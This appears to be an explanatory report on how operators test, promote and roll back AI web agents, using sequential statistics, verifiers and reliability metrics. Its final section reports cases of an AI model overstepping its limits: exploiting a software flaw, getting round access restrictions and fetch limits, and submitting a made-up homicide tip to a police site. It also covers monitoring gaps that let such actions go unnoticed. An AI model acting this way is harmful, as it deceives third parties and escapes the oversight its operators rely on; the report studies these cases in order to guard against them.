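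*AgentAssay* has three verdicts, "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive", which is better than forcing a decision from too little data, but its test for regressions doesn't use a margin in this way. A version passes if the drop isn't significant and the sample was large enough to give the desired power. With 2,940 runs per group and a measured drop of 1.5 points, the kettle agent would pass a one-sided 5% test, although a true drop of 3.2 points would still be compatible with the data. A version fails only if the measured drop is both significant and at least as large as the smallest drop that matters, here 3 points. A version that is exactly 3 points worse will therefore fail only about half the time, however many runs the operator collects. Bhardwaj states a theorem that the test achieves the full desired power, but it doesn't account for this second condition.

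### Checking the results every day

The calculations so far allow one look at the data, at the end. In practice people watch a canary and want to act as soon as something looks wrong, which raises false alarms just as checking a run after every step does. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly this adds up when two treatments are equally good:

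| Evenly spaced looks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level needed at each look to keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth analysis, the difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the corrected 1.58% level, so the result was not strong enough to conclude that either combination was better.

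Software can check results far more often than doctors do. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 canaries with no difference between versions and applied conventional tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000. One test raised a false alarm in 64 of the 100 canaries and another in 57. Their own test, designed for continuous checking, raised none. Developers at Netflix, where they worked, had been rerunning tests meant to be used once.

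Pocock's correction suits an operator who plans a fixed number of looks. With five looks, the kettle canary would need at most about 3,960 runs per group instead of 2,940, and it would often stop sooner.

### A sequential test for the kettle canary

An operator who wants to check after every run can use the kind of test described earlier for stopping single runs, which stays valid no matter how often they check the results. The version below needs only multiplication.

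The software pairs each canary run with a control run from the same day and, if possible, the same shop, before either outcome is known. It then ignores pairs in which both runs succeeded or both failed. If the two versions are equally good, the canary should be the one that failed in about half of the remaining pairs. If the canary succeeds 77% of the time and the control 80%, the canary alone fails in 0.80 × 0.23 = 18.4% of all pairs and the control alone in 0.77 × 0.20 = 15.4%, so the canary is the one that failed in 54.4% of the remaining pairs.

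The evidence, *M*, starts at 1. The software multiplies *M* by 0.544/0.5, or 1.09, whenever only the canary fails, and by 0.456/0.5, or 0.91, whenever only the control fails. The operator rolls back if *M* reaches 20 and promotes if it falls to 1/20. If the versions are equally good, the chance of a rollback is at most 5%. If the canary is 3 or more points worse, the chance of promotion is also at most 5%.

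Standard approximations give these average sizes when the control succeeds 80% of the time:

| Canary's true success rate | Average runs per group | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,140 | promotion |
| 78.5% | 3,450 | either |
| 77% | 2,030 | rollback |
| 70% | 410 | rollback |
| 60% | 190 | rollback |

A single test at the end with the same two 5% risks would need about 4,050 runs per group, whatever the true success rate. Checking results as they arrive saves the most runs when the new version is much worse. At 50 canary runs a day, a version that succeeds only 60% of the time would be rolled back in about four days.

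The simplicity has drawbacks. The multipliers suit an agent that succeeds about 80% of the time, but for one that succeeds 95% of the time, they would treat a fall of only 0.9 points as unacceptable. Pairing also discards 18 of every 19 control runs when the canary has 5% of the traffic. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) gives exact tests that work on blocks of data from two groups and can test for differences other than zero, such as a fall beyond a margin. A canary with a success rate close to 78.5% can stay between the lines for a long time, so the operator needs a maximum number of runs, after which the old version stays.

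Streaming services get answers much faster. In one live case at Netflix, the test of Lindon and colleagues took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on some devices. In another, it took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. The researchers estimate that the previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes. A web agent generates far fewer events, and the software has to give both runs in a pair equal time to produce a result.

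*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a deadline, evaluated on about 2,000 experiments at Meta. Each day from the fifth onward, the software estimates the probability that the final result will pass the usual test, and ends the experiment if that probability is above a very high threshold or below a very low one. Experiments lasted 8 days on average instead of 14, though one that crossed neither threshold could run for 17. These experiments were designed to find improvements and allowed a 10% false-positive rate, so an operator would have to recalculate the thresholds for a canary.

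Perini and colleagues also warn against ignoring a stopping signal. Teams often keep an experiment going to "further validate" an early result. If the signal was to abandon the change, collecting more data gives a bad change more chances to pass by luck. In the kettle test, a canary that had reached 20 might later drift down to 1/20 and be promoted. They recommend that software carry out the decision automatically, with exceptions only for data-quality checks specified in advance.

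### Several runs from the same customer

Assigning whole customers to one version prevents one version from inheriting the other's mistakes, but it makes the runs less informative. Somebody who always shops at a difficult site will have several failures for the same reason. If each customer makes *m* runs, and ρ is the correlation between two runs by the same customer, the operator has to multiply the sample by

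1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The factor follows from a variance formula that Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use for repeated attempts at the same question. Suppose a share ρ of the variance comes from differences between customers and the rest from differences between runs. Averaging over a customer's *m* runs reduces only the second part, so the variance of the overall average is (*m*ρ + 1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent runs. For the kettle canary:

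| Runs per customer | ρ | Multiplier | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1.0 | 2,940 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 4,120 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8,820 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 8,530 |

The right value of ρ for customers is an open question. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on two benchmarks, but these were for repeated attempts at the same question. For a customer who reorders the same groceries every week, ρ may be close to those values, but it is probably much lower for one who asks for something new each time. An operator can estimate ρ from old logs of a single version.

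Running the canary for longer doesn't help much if the same customers keep coming back. Perini and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to days. If any two days' results have a correlation of 0.2, then 14 days of data carry as much information as 3.9 independent days, and no number of days would carry more than 5 independent days' worth. The operator would do better to add customers. For the same reason, the sequential test above should use only one run from each customer, such as the first.

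### When the mix of tasks changes

A canary can look worse without failing more often at anything. Suppose both versions succeed in 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, but the canary happens to receive more hard tasks:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 75% of runs | 25% of runs | 80% |
| Canary | 67.5% of runs | 32.5% of runs | 77% |

The result is the same 3-point fall the operator was looking for. Random assignment makes the two mixes equal on average, but a few heavy users can make them unequal in a small canary. Letting customers volunteer for the new version could do the same, since volunteers may ask for harder tasks.

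The remedy is to stratify by comparing the versions separately for each type of task or site, then averaging the differences with the same weights for both versions. In the example, the difference is zero in both rows, so the average is zero. Stratifying also reduces noise. If a new version were 3 points worse on both easy and hard tasks, a stratified comparison would need about 2,410 runs per group instead of 2,940. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that a related method, which adjusts statistically for known differences, clearly shortened a streaming company's canary test.

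The operator must group runs only by facts fixed before each run, such as the customer's request and the shop named in it. If the operator grouped runs by number of steps, they could miss faults in a new version that turned short runs into long ones.

Runs can also be missing from the log. Spotify's rule includes a check that each version received its planned share of traffic. If 40,000 customers take part and 5% should get the canary, the operator expects about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 44. A count of 1,850 is too low to be explained by chance. The new version may be crashing before logging starts, which would leave its worst failures out of the success rate.

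Differences between tasks cause similar problems in tests before release. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) points out that pooling scores across tasks can make an agent's configurations seem more consistently different than they are on any one task. Running both versions on the same tasks avoids much of this noise. For a fixed number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend covering more tasks before repeating any. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each.

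### Rare but severe errors

A success rate says almost nothing about errors such as paying the wrong person, which might happen once in thousands of runs. Suppose the canary makes *n* independent runs without one. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that the clean record leaves plausible:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Sadhuka and colleagues use the same arithmetic to find the smallest calibration set their alarm needs. If all 2,940 runs of the kettle canary were clean, they would show only that the error happens less than about once in 980 runs. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 clean runs, which would take more than a year and a half at 50 canary runs a day. One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs, and two raise it to about 63,000.

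Each of those runs also needs a check that can detect the error. If the check catches only half of such errors, the operator needs 60,000 runs.

Staged tests can help when the operator knows what makes an error likely. Suppose an agent returns the wrong item only when the customer has bought two similar items, which is true of 1% of requests. If the agent handles 300 such cases on a test account without a mistake, its error rate in these cases is probably below 1%, so its rate of wrong returns across all requests is probably below 1 in 10,000. This estimate covers only the kind of error the operator anticipated, and it holds only if the staged cases are as difficult as real ones.

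A single severe error calls for an immediate pause, but it doesn't prove that the version exceeds the limit. A version that averages exactly one such error per 10,000 runs has a 15% chance of making at least one in a canary of 1,620 runs. Two errors would be much stronger evidence, since that version has only about a 1% chance of making two or more.

### More metrics, sites and versions

Large operators have more runs, but they also test more metrics. If an operator tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, a harmless version has a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Bhardwaj uses the Holm correction, which compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't small enough. The kettle canary's 3-point fall would need about 5,590 runs per group to be significant at the strictest of these levels.

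Promotion has the opposite problem, because a good version that has to pass every non-inferiority test has many chances to fail. Schultzberg and colleagues show that the operator doesn't need to make the individual tests stricter in this case, since requiring a pass on every test gives a bad version no extra chance of promotion. But if each of ten independent tests has 80% power, a good version will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Restoring 80% power overall requires 98% power per test, which raises the sample size for a 3-point margin from about 2,790 to about 5,730 runs per group. An operator that adds metrics as a precaution may therefore be able to promote very few versions.

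Breaking the results down by shop and type of task requires even more runs. Splitting 2,940 canary runs across 20 shops and 5 types of task leaves about 29 in each of the 100 cells. With equal groups, the operator could reliably detect a fall in a given cell only if it were about 33 points or more, and testing every cell at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms. After a correction for 100 tests, the fall would have to be roughly 50 points to be detected reliably. More traffic helps the big shops first, and the small ones may still have only a handful of runs each.

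Sequential tests handle this a little better. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) studies many comparisons using evidence measures of the same kind as *M*. The simplest correction for 100 cells raises the rollback line from 20 to 2,000. Because the evidence multiplies, reaching the higher line takes only about 2.5 times as many runs. Naming a few important cells in advance, such as payments and the largest shops, is still wise. Unexpected results in other cells can then be checked in a new test with fresh runs.

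Testing several versions at once creates another bias. If four equally good versions each make 1,620 runs, the top scorer will appear about 1 point better than it is, because the operator picked the luckiest. All four also share one control group, so an unusually good week for the control makes every candidate look worse than it is. Perini and colleagues note a related bias in experiments that stop early, which means their estimated effects need a correction.

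More data can't fix a biased measurement. With 100,000 runs per group, the interval for the change is only about ±0.35 points, so even a small difference between the verifier's error rates on the two versions could look like a significant improvement.

### When can a cheap signal stand in for success?

A canary can also track the number of steps per run, which is easier to measure than success because nobody has to judge the outcomes. If the standard deviation of the step count is half its mean, about 390 runs per group are enough to detect a 10% change in the mean. However, a change in step count may not indicate a change in the success rate.

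In this invented case, the old version reopens the order page after "Submit return" and tries again if the return is missing. The new version skips the check:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of up to 20 steps | 75% of runs, 90% succeed | 90% of runs, 80% succeed |
| Longer runs | 25% of runs, 50% succeed | 10% of runs, 50% succeed |
| All runs | 80% succeed | 77% succeed |

Short runs succeed more often than long ones in both versions, so step count predicts success well within each version. An operator who applied the old version's success rates to the new mix of run lengths would expect overall success to rise to 86%. The success rate instead fell to 77%, because the new version shortened its runs by skipping the step that caught its mistakes.

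A substitute signal is safe only if a given change in it still corresponds to the same change in success after a new release. It isn't enough for the signal to predict which individual runs fail. The operator can check whether past releases that improved the signal also improved audited success, but it may have only a dozen releases to compare, each with a success rate uncertain by a percentage point or more. Schultzberg and colleagues say that designing a good overall measure generally takes prolonged research, even for ordinary products.

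Bhardwaj combines many easily collected signals into a "behavioural fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing each run's tools, reasoning and output. In one comparison, a test on these fingerprints detected 86% of regressions, while a test on pass rates detected none. This could be valuable when the agent's behaviour should not have changed, for example if a supplier replaces the model without notice. But in a canary, the operator has deliberately changed the agent, so a test that detects different behaviour will often flag a better version as well as a worse one.

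Complaints are closer to what the operator cares about, and they are also easy to count. If 5% of customers use the canary and the versions are equally good, about 5% of complaints should concern the canary at any hour. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a sequential test for such counts that works even when their overall rate changes during the day. A growing share of complaints is a good reason to pause a canary, but a low share is weaker evidence for promoting it, since a customer whose return never went through may not find out for two weeks.

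## What promotion and rollback rules have been proposed for agents?

Once an operator knows how many runs it needs, it also needs a rule for deciding from the results whether to promote the agent or roll it back. Three papers from 2026 give complete procedures for this. One paper tests its rule on an internal staging system, another in a simulation with invented numbers, and the third by replaying recorded data. None of these tests used live traffic or a web agent.

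### A gate before release

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a check on a marketing assistant built from eight specialised agents. Whenever developers merged new code, software ran a bank of test conversations on the new build and calculated five scores:

| Score | Target | Rollback below |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed without a recorded problem | at least 80% | 56% |
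| Context kept over several turns | at least 90% | 63% |
| 95th percentile of response time | under 15 seconds | none stated |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 66.5% |
| Answers that cite evidence when they should | at least 80% | 56% |

The verdict is "promote" if all five scores meet their targets and "rollback" if any score falls below 70% of its target. Any other result is a "hold", which engineers investigate.

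The published pseudocode compares every score with its target in the same way, so the 70% rule makes no sense for response time, where lower is better. As written, it would roll back a build that responds in under 10.5 seconds and hold one that responds in between 10.5 and 15 seconds. All 38 recorded runs were faster than 15 seconds, so it would have promoted none of them. The log shows 36 promotions, so the real software must have handled response time differently. Anyone who copies the pseudocode would need to reverse the comparison for response time.

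The trial lasted four weeks and covered more than 20 internal releases. The gate promoted 36 runs, rolled back two and held none. The two it rolled back were the first two, in which only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any. Without the evidence score, the gate would have promoted all 38 runs, so the other four scores never changed a verdict. The assistant had no outside customers yet, so nobody could compare the verdicts with what happened to users.

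Two people also judged 60 of the answers. One agreed with the gate on 67% and the other on 63%, little or no better than chance (kappas of 0.17 and 0.00). Some disagreement was inevitable because the gate had failed 16 of the answers for being slow, which doesn't show in the text. But a language-model judge also rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented features and cut-off text.

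The targets are also loose, since earlier runs had succeeded on 92% to 95% of tests and a build could lose 12 points and still pass. The gate never compares a build with the one before it. During the trial, the question bank grew from 59 to 133 tests and the success rate drifted down. Maiorano attributes this to harder questions, but acknowledges that only a fixed set of questions could confirm it.

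The gate also doesn't account for chance variation in test results. With 59 tests, a build that truly succeeds 75% of the time has about a 16% chance of reaching the 80% target. Two of the promotions came from runs with only 13 tests, and even a perfect score on 13 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%.

Still, a gate like this takes little time, since the median run took less than seven minutes. An operator could run the kettle agent through a similar set of tasks on a test account and catch gross faults before they affect customers.

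### An audit before the canary

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* was written for agents that change their own prompts, memories or tools, but an operator could apply its procedure to any new version. A version passes through four states:

1. **Candidate.** The operator freezes the version, having already fixed the metrics and margins.
2. **Audit-passed.** The new version and the one it is compared with have attempted the same fresh tasks. At least one main objective has improved by a set minimum, no protected capability has fallen by more than its margin, and the version has passed every mandatory check, such as limits on which tools it may use.
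3. **Canary.** The version runs with limited traffic, permissions or workload.
4. **Committed.** The version has met canary criteria set in advance and becomes the current one. If it fails them, the operator restores the old version.

The audit can end in acceptance, rejection or an inconclusive result. The old version stays in place unless the new one is accepted, but the operator logs rejections and inconclusive results separately. More data might settle an inconclusive case if the operator planned for extra sampling or uses a test that allows checking the results repeatedly as data comes in.

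The operator compares each new version with the current one on the main objectives, but with an older, fixed reference on protected capabilities. This guards against a series of releases that each lose a couple of points. The operator can replace the reference only after testing the replacement against it, and the losses permitted at each replacement add up. With a margin of 3 points and two replacements that each allowed a 2-point loss, the current version could be up to 7 points below the original reference.

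The audit also corrects for a verifier that flatters the new version. Let *d* be the average improvement according to the verifier, measured on *n* tasks. Let *w* be the average amount by which the verifier overstates the improvement, measured on *m* separate tasks with a more trustworthy check. The lower bound on the real improvement is

*d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − *w* − √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*)

where *e* and *c* are the permitted chances that each estimate is wrong by more than its allowance. Suppose the verifier reports a 12-point improvement and overstates improvements by 4 points. With 20,000 tasks for *d*, 80,000 for *w* and error chances of 0.5%, each square root comes to 2.3 points, so the lower bound is 3.4 points. If the operator requires a 5-point improvement, the result is inconclusive.

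Each successive version gets a smaller share of the total error allowance, so the chance of ever accepting one that breaks the statistical requirements stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, no matter how many versions the operator audits.

This protection requires a lot of data. In the paper's example, a version whose true result is 10 points above the threshold needs 84,564 observations per test if it is the first version audited, and 231,929 if it is the hundredth. A version only 3 points above the threshold would need about 940,000 if audited first. The kettle canary needed about 2,790 runs per group to rule out a 3-point fall. Much of the difference arises because the paper's formulas assume the worst possible variance, the verifier is calibrated afresh for every version, and a good version must have a 99% chance of passing instead of 80%.

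The paper tested the audit only on simulated scores, in 3,000 campaigns of ten versions each. When the verifier overstated improvements by 25 points, a rule without the correction accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 campaigns, and the corrected rule never did. But the corrected rule accepted a harmful version in every campaign of a further test, where the overstatement was 5 points on the calibration tasks and 25 points on the tasks being judged. A large calibration sample doesn't prevent this error if its tasks don't resemble the ones the verifier will judge.

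The statistical guarantee does not extend beyond the audit. The paper recommends fixing canary criteria in advance and using tests that remain valid when people check repeatedly, but it leaves the operator to choose the criteria.

An operator could add shadow runs between the audit and the canary. The evidence for this comes from a simulated robot arm, so it supports only a narrow point. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, upgraded the arm's skills over six rounds and report that shadow deployment revealed "40% of upgrade regressions invisible to sandbox evaluation alone". This could mean that the sandbox missed 40% of all regressions, or that shadow runs caught 40% of those it missed, but either way shadow runs found faults that the sandbox had not. They would find fewer faults in the kettle agent, because they have to stop before "Submit return".

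### A canary that waits for outcomes

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* has the most detailed canary rule of the three. It deals with classifiers, models that sort incoming data into categories, which gradually become less accurate as the data changes. The software retrains a classifier only if a detector signals a change, at least 70% of the correct answers in the training period are known, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points. If there are signs of trouble but not all these conditions are met, it sends an alert and keeps the current model.

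A retrained model then goes through two stages. It receives 20% of the traffic until 300 of its outcomes are known, then all of the traffic until 600 more are known, while the old model keeps making predictions in the background. The software rolls back at either stage if any of these things happens:

- The new model is more than 3 points less accurate than the old one.
- It does worse than always guessing the most common answer.
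- The incoming data looks corrupted.
- Too few outcomes arrive before a time limit.

Surviving both stages isn't enough for promotion. The software also looks at the cases in the second stage where exactly one of the two models was right. If the new model was right in *a* of them and the old one in *b*, promotion requires

(*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*) ≥ 1

If the new model wins 35 to 25, the result is 1.29 and it replaces the old model. If it wins 32 to 28, the result is 0.52 and the old model stays.

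This test favours the old version. Suppose an operator applied it to 600 pairs of kettle runs, and the old version succeeded 80% of the time. A new version would pass about 1% of the time if it were 3 percentage points worse, about 16% if it were equally good, and about 63% if it were 3 points better.

The researchers replayed 13 data streams. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it any chance of rollback, gave better overall results on 11 of the streams. The canary had rejected many new models that would have been more useful than the ageing ones they were meant to replace. The result may differ when retraining carries a higher penalty. The study also treated all wrong predictions as equally bad, whereas an operator might consider returning a toaster by mistake much worse than failing to return one.

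The paper tested different window sizes and rollback margins for the canary and found no settings that worked best everywhere. Sending 10% of traffic to the new model instead of 20% gained the equivalent of 12,384 correct predictions on one stream and lost the equivalent of 2,945 on another. Across a group of four streams, halving and doubling the window sizes both improved on the default, while changing the margin to 1 or 5 points made no clear difference. Operators would therefore do better to replay a rule on their own logs than to copy these settings.

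### Minimum scores for reliability

Success rates leave out qualities that an operator may also want to protect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions, which for the kettle agent would mean:

| Dimension | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated attempts at the same return end the same way, with similar steps and costs |
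| Robustness | whether the agent copes with timeouts, a changed data format or a reworded request |
| Predictability | whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| Safety | how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are |

To measure consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times. A task that the agent completes in a share *p* of its attempts scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds at three tasks out of five and always fails at the other two has the same 60% success rate as one that succeeds in 60% of its attempts at every task, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.04. The first is easier to deploy safely, because the operator can avoid giving it the two tasks it fails.

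The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Overall reliability rose only slightly over the period and lagged behind accuracy. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA, whose tasks can involve web browsing. The newest models broke fewer rules and most were better calibrated, but consistency remained modest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models released after May 2026 may do better, but an operator can't assume that a new version with a higher success rate is also more reliable.

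Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production. They propose no numbers and haven't tested such a rule. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures. They also warn that developers can optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

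Their open questions include which signals best predict an impending failure and how to set the thresholds for a warning, pause, rollback or shutdown. They suggest that thresholds could depend on how critical the task is and whether the action is reversible. A monitor that is itself an AI agent may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches.

### When evidence is missing

If a rule lists only reasons to roll back, it will promote a version that received no traffic, because a version with no runs has no failures. A promotion rule therefore needs a minimum number of runs with known outcomes. It also needs a response for each way in which evidence can be missing:

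| What is missing | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Enough runs | continue the canary without widening it |
| Outcomes, such as refunds still pending | wait until a deadline set in advance, then keep the old version |
| All monitoring data | stop sending runs to the canary |
| Verdicts on more runs of one version than of the other | have people check a sample of the undecided runs |

Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) also study a simulated robot arm in *ICAN-DEPLOY*, which is relevant to the third row. Their software rolls back if the program that supplies the canary's metrics crashes. They point out that a simpler design could record the canary as failed but leave the new version running. The paper's proofs concern whether the robot keeps the same certified identity during an upgrade, and don't show that the software's promotion decisions are right.

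Undecided runs can matter more than sampling noise. In this invented example, each version of the kettle agent makes 1,000 runs:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 790 | 190 | 20 | 79% to 81% |
| Canary | 780 | 170 | 50 | 78% to 83% |

Even before allowing for chance, the canary could be anywhere from 3 points worse to 4 points better. If the operator drops the undecided runs, the canary appears to be ahead, 82.1% to 80.6%. Collecting more runs won't narrow the range if the same share stays undecided.

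Keeping the old version, the usual default when evidence runs out, isn't always safe. If several shops redesign their returns pages, the old kettle agent may be failing too, and each week of waiting means more failed returns. The software in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* normally waits after a rollback for poor quality before trying another new model. In an emergency like this, it can end the wait early if accuracy has fallen much further than the usual 5-point trigger, enough outcomes are known and the data is clean.

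### How the rules compare

| | Maiorano | *Evidence-Governed Adoption* | *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where thresholds come from | the system's earlier test runs | margins the operator sets in advance | defaults, varied in replays |
| Control of errors | none | limit on false acceptances over all versions, for the audit only | mild test for promotion, no calibrated limit on false rollbacks |
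| Site changes and version changes | not separated | both versions attempt the same tasks | both models see the same inputs, with a separate check for bad data |
| Who may override | engineers decide after a "hold" | a named authority can stop the canary | software, under fixed conditions |

None of the thresholds is based on the harm a bad release would do. Maiorano chose targets below the system's normal scores. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* calculates sample sizes from margins that the operator has to supply.

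The best way to separate the effects of site changes from those of version changes is to give both versions the same task at the same time. This is safe with a classifier, because a second prediction changes nothing. With a web agent, operators can do it for price comparisons but not for tasks which change something, such as returns. For those, they still have to assign customers randomly to one version or the other and compare the groups.

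The classifier study's software treats a rollback caused by bad data differently from one caused by a bad model, a distinction that would transfer well to web agents. After bad data, the software blocks retraining until 200 inputs in a row look clean or a time limit expires, and nothing can override the block. A web operator could similarly record why each canary ended. If a shop's outage was to blame, the same version should get another trial once the shop is working. Developers have to fix the agent before another trial if it caused the failure itself.

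The papers cover overrides that stop a release in more detail than overrides that force one through. This emphasis is sensible because pausing a canary usually does less harm than promoting a bad version. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update because of favourable numbers, even though its testers had doubts. An operator could let any reviewer pause a canary, and require someone outside the release team to approve a promotion that the rule would block.

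### Testing the rule itself

None of these papers proposes a live canary rule that controls error rates, accounts for an imperfect verifier and changing websites, and sets separate limits for severe errors. An operator could assemble one from the parts, but would then have to measure how often the whole rule makes the wrong decision.

Testing a promotion rule is difficult because the rule produces only one verdict per release, however many runs each release involves. To show with 95% confidence that a rule promotes fewer than 10% of bad versions, an operator would have to see it stop 29 bad versions in a row. If the operator releases a version every week and one in ten is bad, that would take more than five years.

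The operator could get the evidence sooner by testing the rule on deliberately damaged versions of the agent, run on test accounts. It could remove the instruction to check the order page, swap in a weaker model, or make the agent choose the wrong item in 3% of test returns. It should also test some harmless changes to see how often the rule blocks a good version. The results would apply only to the kinds of damage the operator included.

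## What can a rollback not undo?

However good a release rule is, a bad version will handle some real requests before the operator withdraws it. Rolling back the kettle agent may take only minutes and protects the next customer, but it doesn't help the customer whose toaster is already on its way back to the shop. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes that a rollback restores the agent's configuration but can't undo irreversible actions outside it. Most of a web agent's mistakes end up in other companies' databases, which the operator hasn't backed up.

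### What stays behind

| What the withdrawn version did | Possible correction | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the wrong item | cancel the order or return the item | postage, a non-refundable fare |
| Sent a message | send a correction | the recipient may already have acted on it |
| Submitted a form | ask the website's owner to withdraw it | a record, and any decision based on it |
| Deleted a record | restore it from the site's bin or backup | the loss of anything the site didn't keep |
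| Left a run half finished | check the site, then complete or cancel the task | missing or duplicate steps |
| Saved a false memory | remove it | mistakes the restored version has made by relying on it |

In the first four rows, the correction depends on someone else's cooperation and often has a deadline. The operator has more control over the last two but is also more likely to forget them.

A rollback usually changes which version receives new requests, so runs in progress may continue on the withdrawn version. If runs last ten minutes on average, a canary with 500 runs a day has three or four in progress at any moment. Stopping them all at once can be unsafe. An agent changing a flight may have cancelled the old booking but not yet made the new one, in which case somebody should finish the task. If the kettle agent has just clicked "Submit return", the operator should check the order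 page before handing the task to the old version.

Notes that the new version saved to memory can still affect the agent after a rollback. If one says that a customer doesn't want to be asked before the agent submits a return, the restored version will read it and may stop asking. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* counts persistent memory as part of an agent's configuration, so a complete rollback would restore the earlier memory too. But restoring last week's copy would also erase true facts saved since then, such as a new address or the number of a return already submitted. If the software labels each note with the version that wrote it, the operator can set aside the suspect notes and check them. Until they are checked, the agent will ask some customers for information they have already given.

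### A false tip to the police

Unwanted actions can stay on someone else's website for a long time before anybody notices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
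- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages

These cases all happened in evaluations and internal use, not in a customer deployment, so they don't show how often customers' agents do such things.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model told the police it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating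 accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of the discovery. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considers the impact of the cases it has found minimal. The spam marking helped in this case, but an operator can't count on that. Withdrawing the model on 19 July would have left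 the tip in the website's records.

A monitor that looked for errors or repeated clicks would probably not have flagged this run, because the agent completed a form and the site accepted it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact, though it monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time.

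Searching more logs helps only if the search looks for the right thing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. That filter wouldn't narrow the search for a web agent, because every run contains web addresses. The agent's operator could instead filter for runs in which it submitted, bought, sent or deleted something.

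After the false tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The shutoff prevents further cases, but while it lasts the company can't use those evaluations to learn how Claude behaves on live websites.

### Costly actions behind equal scores

An operator that watches only the success rate can miss harmful actions even when its logs contain many of them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents based on nine models 21,730 times across nine benchmarks, then used language models to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for particular behaviours. Some agents had taken actions that would be catastrophic in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. The researchers point out that web benchmarks give the same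 accuracy score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details while attempting the task.

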